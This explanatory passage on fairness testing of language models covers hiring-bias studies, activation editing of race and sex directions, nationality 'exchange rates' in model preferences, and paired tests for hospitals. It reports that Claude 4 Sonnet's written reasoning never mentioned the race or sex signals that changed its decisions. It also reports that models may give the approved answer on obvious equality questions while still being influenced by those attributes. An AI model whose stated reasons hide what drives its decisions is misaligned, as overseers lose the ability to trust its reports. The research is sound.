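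This makes neutralising difficult. If the effect of dialect changes direction between logic and algorithms, there is no single weight to remove.

### Telling a model to ignore race and sex

The obvious remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models the same CVs under names that signalled a Black or white, male or female applicant, along with one of four instructions to avoid bias. When the task description was simple, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

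The gaps came back when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap was 6 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed this gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gaps across all the models and settings were about 12 percentage points.

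These gaps favoured Black and female applicants, the opposite of what the dialect studies might suggest. The models and tasks differed, but a designer cannot assume that results for one signal of race hold for others. A gap in either direction would be a problem for an American employer, since Title VII also protects white and male applicants.

Removing names from CVs did not remove the bias. Open models favoured anonymous CVs that mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory by up to 7.6 points. The college still signalled race, which is redundant encoding in ordinary prose. The models' written reasons didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the signal of race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

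Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal calculations. As a network reads text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts that signalled one group, did the same for the other group, and used the difference to find a direction $u$ that tracks race or sex. They then changed every activation $v$ as follows:

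$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every activation to that midpoint along the direction, which resembles neutralising.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college signals, although the directions came from texts that signalled race and sex in other ways. Most models' performance suffered little, but one model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a hospital that rents a commercial model would depend on the developer to apply it. The study covered only two races and two sexes, and did not test age or disability. Blurring race inside a model could also interfere with legitimate tasks, such as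 finding the Black patients who were owed waiting time.

### Trading lives by nationality

A model can also give weight to an attribute that its developer never meant to include. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options, repeated the questions and fitted a utility to each outcome, much as the Bradley-Terry model fits scores. For each country $X$ they then fitted a curve showing how utility rises with the number of lives $N$:

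$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Setting two countries' utilities equal gives an exchange rate between lives in those countries. The number of American lives worth one Japanese life is $e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a_{\text{US}}}$, which came to roughly 10 for GPT-4o.

That figure is less precise than it sounds, because the formula magnifies small differences. In an invented example, suppose $b$ is 0.46 higher for Japan. One Japanese life is then worth 10 American lives if $a$ is 0.2, but only about 3 if $a$ is 0.4. A striking exchange rate therefore need not reflect a strong preference.

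The lack of a third, neutral answer is a more serious problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time. Bigman and Gray had found the same pattern in people's answers when the lives being compared differed by sex.

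Khan and colleagues show that the exchange rates are poor evidence of a settled view about whose life matters more, but they do not rule out that nationality influences a model's decisions. A model may have learned to give the approved answer when a question is obviously about equality. Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether it would be acceptable to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, the average answer was 3.3 when the victim was a man and 1 when the victim was a woman. This difference disappeared when they asked GPT-4 to rank the moral violations directly.

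Research on newer models supports both sides. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of countries for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini. The rankings predicted 93% of choices not used in the fitting, so they are not just noise. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the order of countries shifts with the context in which someone uses the model. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the details of outcomes step by step and found that models' preferences were much less coherent than earlier work suggested. A hospital should therefore test the effect of nationality in the task it plans to use the model for, since an exchange rate from a different task may not apply.

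### Written rules in place of a list

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to treat similar cases consistently. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution includes equal and fair treatment among the values its models should weigh, and tells them not to help businesses discriminate illegally against users. Both companies revise these documents, so reviewers should read the current versions.

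These rules resemble a discrimination statute more than an attribute list. They set out in general terms what must not count, but not whether a patient's dependants should count, or by how much. A promise of consistency also doesn't settle which cases are similar, a point Sen made about treating like cases alike. Developers train models to follow such rules, which should work better than adding an instruction to a prompt. Given the hiring results, though, a hospital should check whether the model follows them.

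### Paired tests

A paired test presents the same case twice, changing only the signal of a protected attribute, and counts how often the decision changes. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 pairs of patient notes that differ only in whether the patient has a typically white or typically Black name. The model recommends a transplant only under the white name in 60 pairs and only under the Black name in 40. The net gap is 2 percentage points. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the hospital should test more notes before drawing a conclusion. It should also run some identical notes twice, because many models' answers vary at random.

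The hiring and dialect studies suggest some further precautions:

- Use the full prompt that the hospital will use in practice, since a few added details can bring a gap back.
- Report results separately for each kind of case, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.
- Test several signals of the same attribute, such as names, dialect and colleges.
- Check what else the signal conveys. A college may suggest prestige as well as race, and a clumsy translation may change more than the dialect.

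A paired test can find only the signals that the tester thought of changing, and free text contains far more possible signals than anyone could test.

### Asking the model what matters

Another approach is to ask a language model to list the morally relevant features of a case. Kierans and colleagues discuss a 2024 project that asked models to pick out the important information across variations of a scenario. This worked in controlled settings, but they argue that neither it nor any general method carries over to new situations. Researchers also lack a unified account of how people identify these features. Kierans and colleagues think it would help to write down what different moral theories treat as relevant, since a utilitarian and a Kantian look for different things in the same case, though a hospital would still have to choose between the theories.

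The attributes a model names may also differ from the ones it uses. Kierans and colleagues warn that a model can list a consideration without taking it into account. The hiring study found the reverse, with race affecting decisions but never appearing in the reasons. A model's list is therefore useful for suggesting attributes that people forgot, but it is not a record of what influenced the model's decisions.

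Deleting unwanted features from the text has limits too. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models descriptions of 14,000 real Europeans and asked the models to answer survey questions as those people. When the researchers withheld the description's most influential attribute, the second most influential became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions, though it did not necessarily stand in for the withheld one. When they withheld the top three, the remaining attributes recovered only 14% to 19% of the lost influence. Even so, a hospital that deletes names from its notes should repeat its paired tests, because something else in the notes may now matter more.

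The same study gives a reason not to use language models in place of survey respondents. The descriptions explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real people's. A designer who asked a model to play a 70-year-old or a parent of three would get a caricature of their views.

For a decision like kidney allocation, a hospital can avoid much of this by restoring the written attribute list. The language model would read the notes and fill in a form with only the permitted attributes, such as years on dialysis, and a separate formula with published weights would rank the patients. The notes would then affect the ranking only through the form. The model could still fill in the form less accurately for patients who write in African American English, so the hospital would need to run paired tests on that step and have staff check a sample of the forms against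 the notes.
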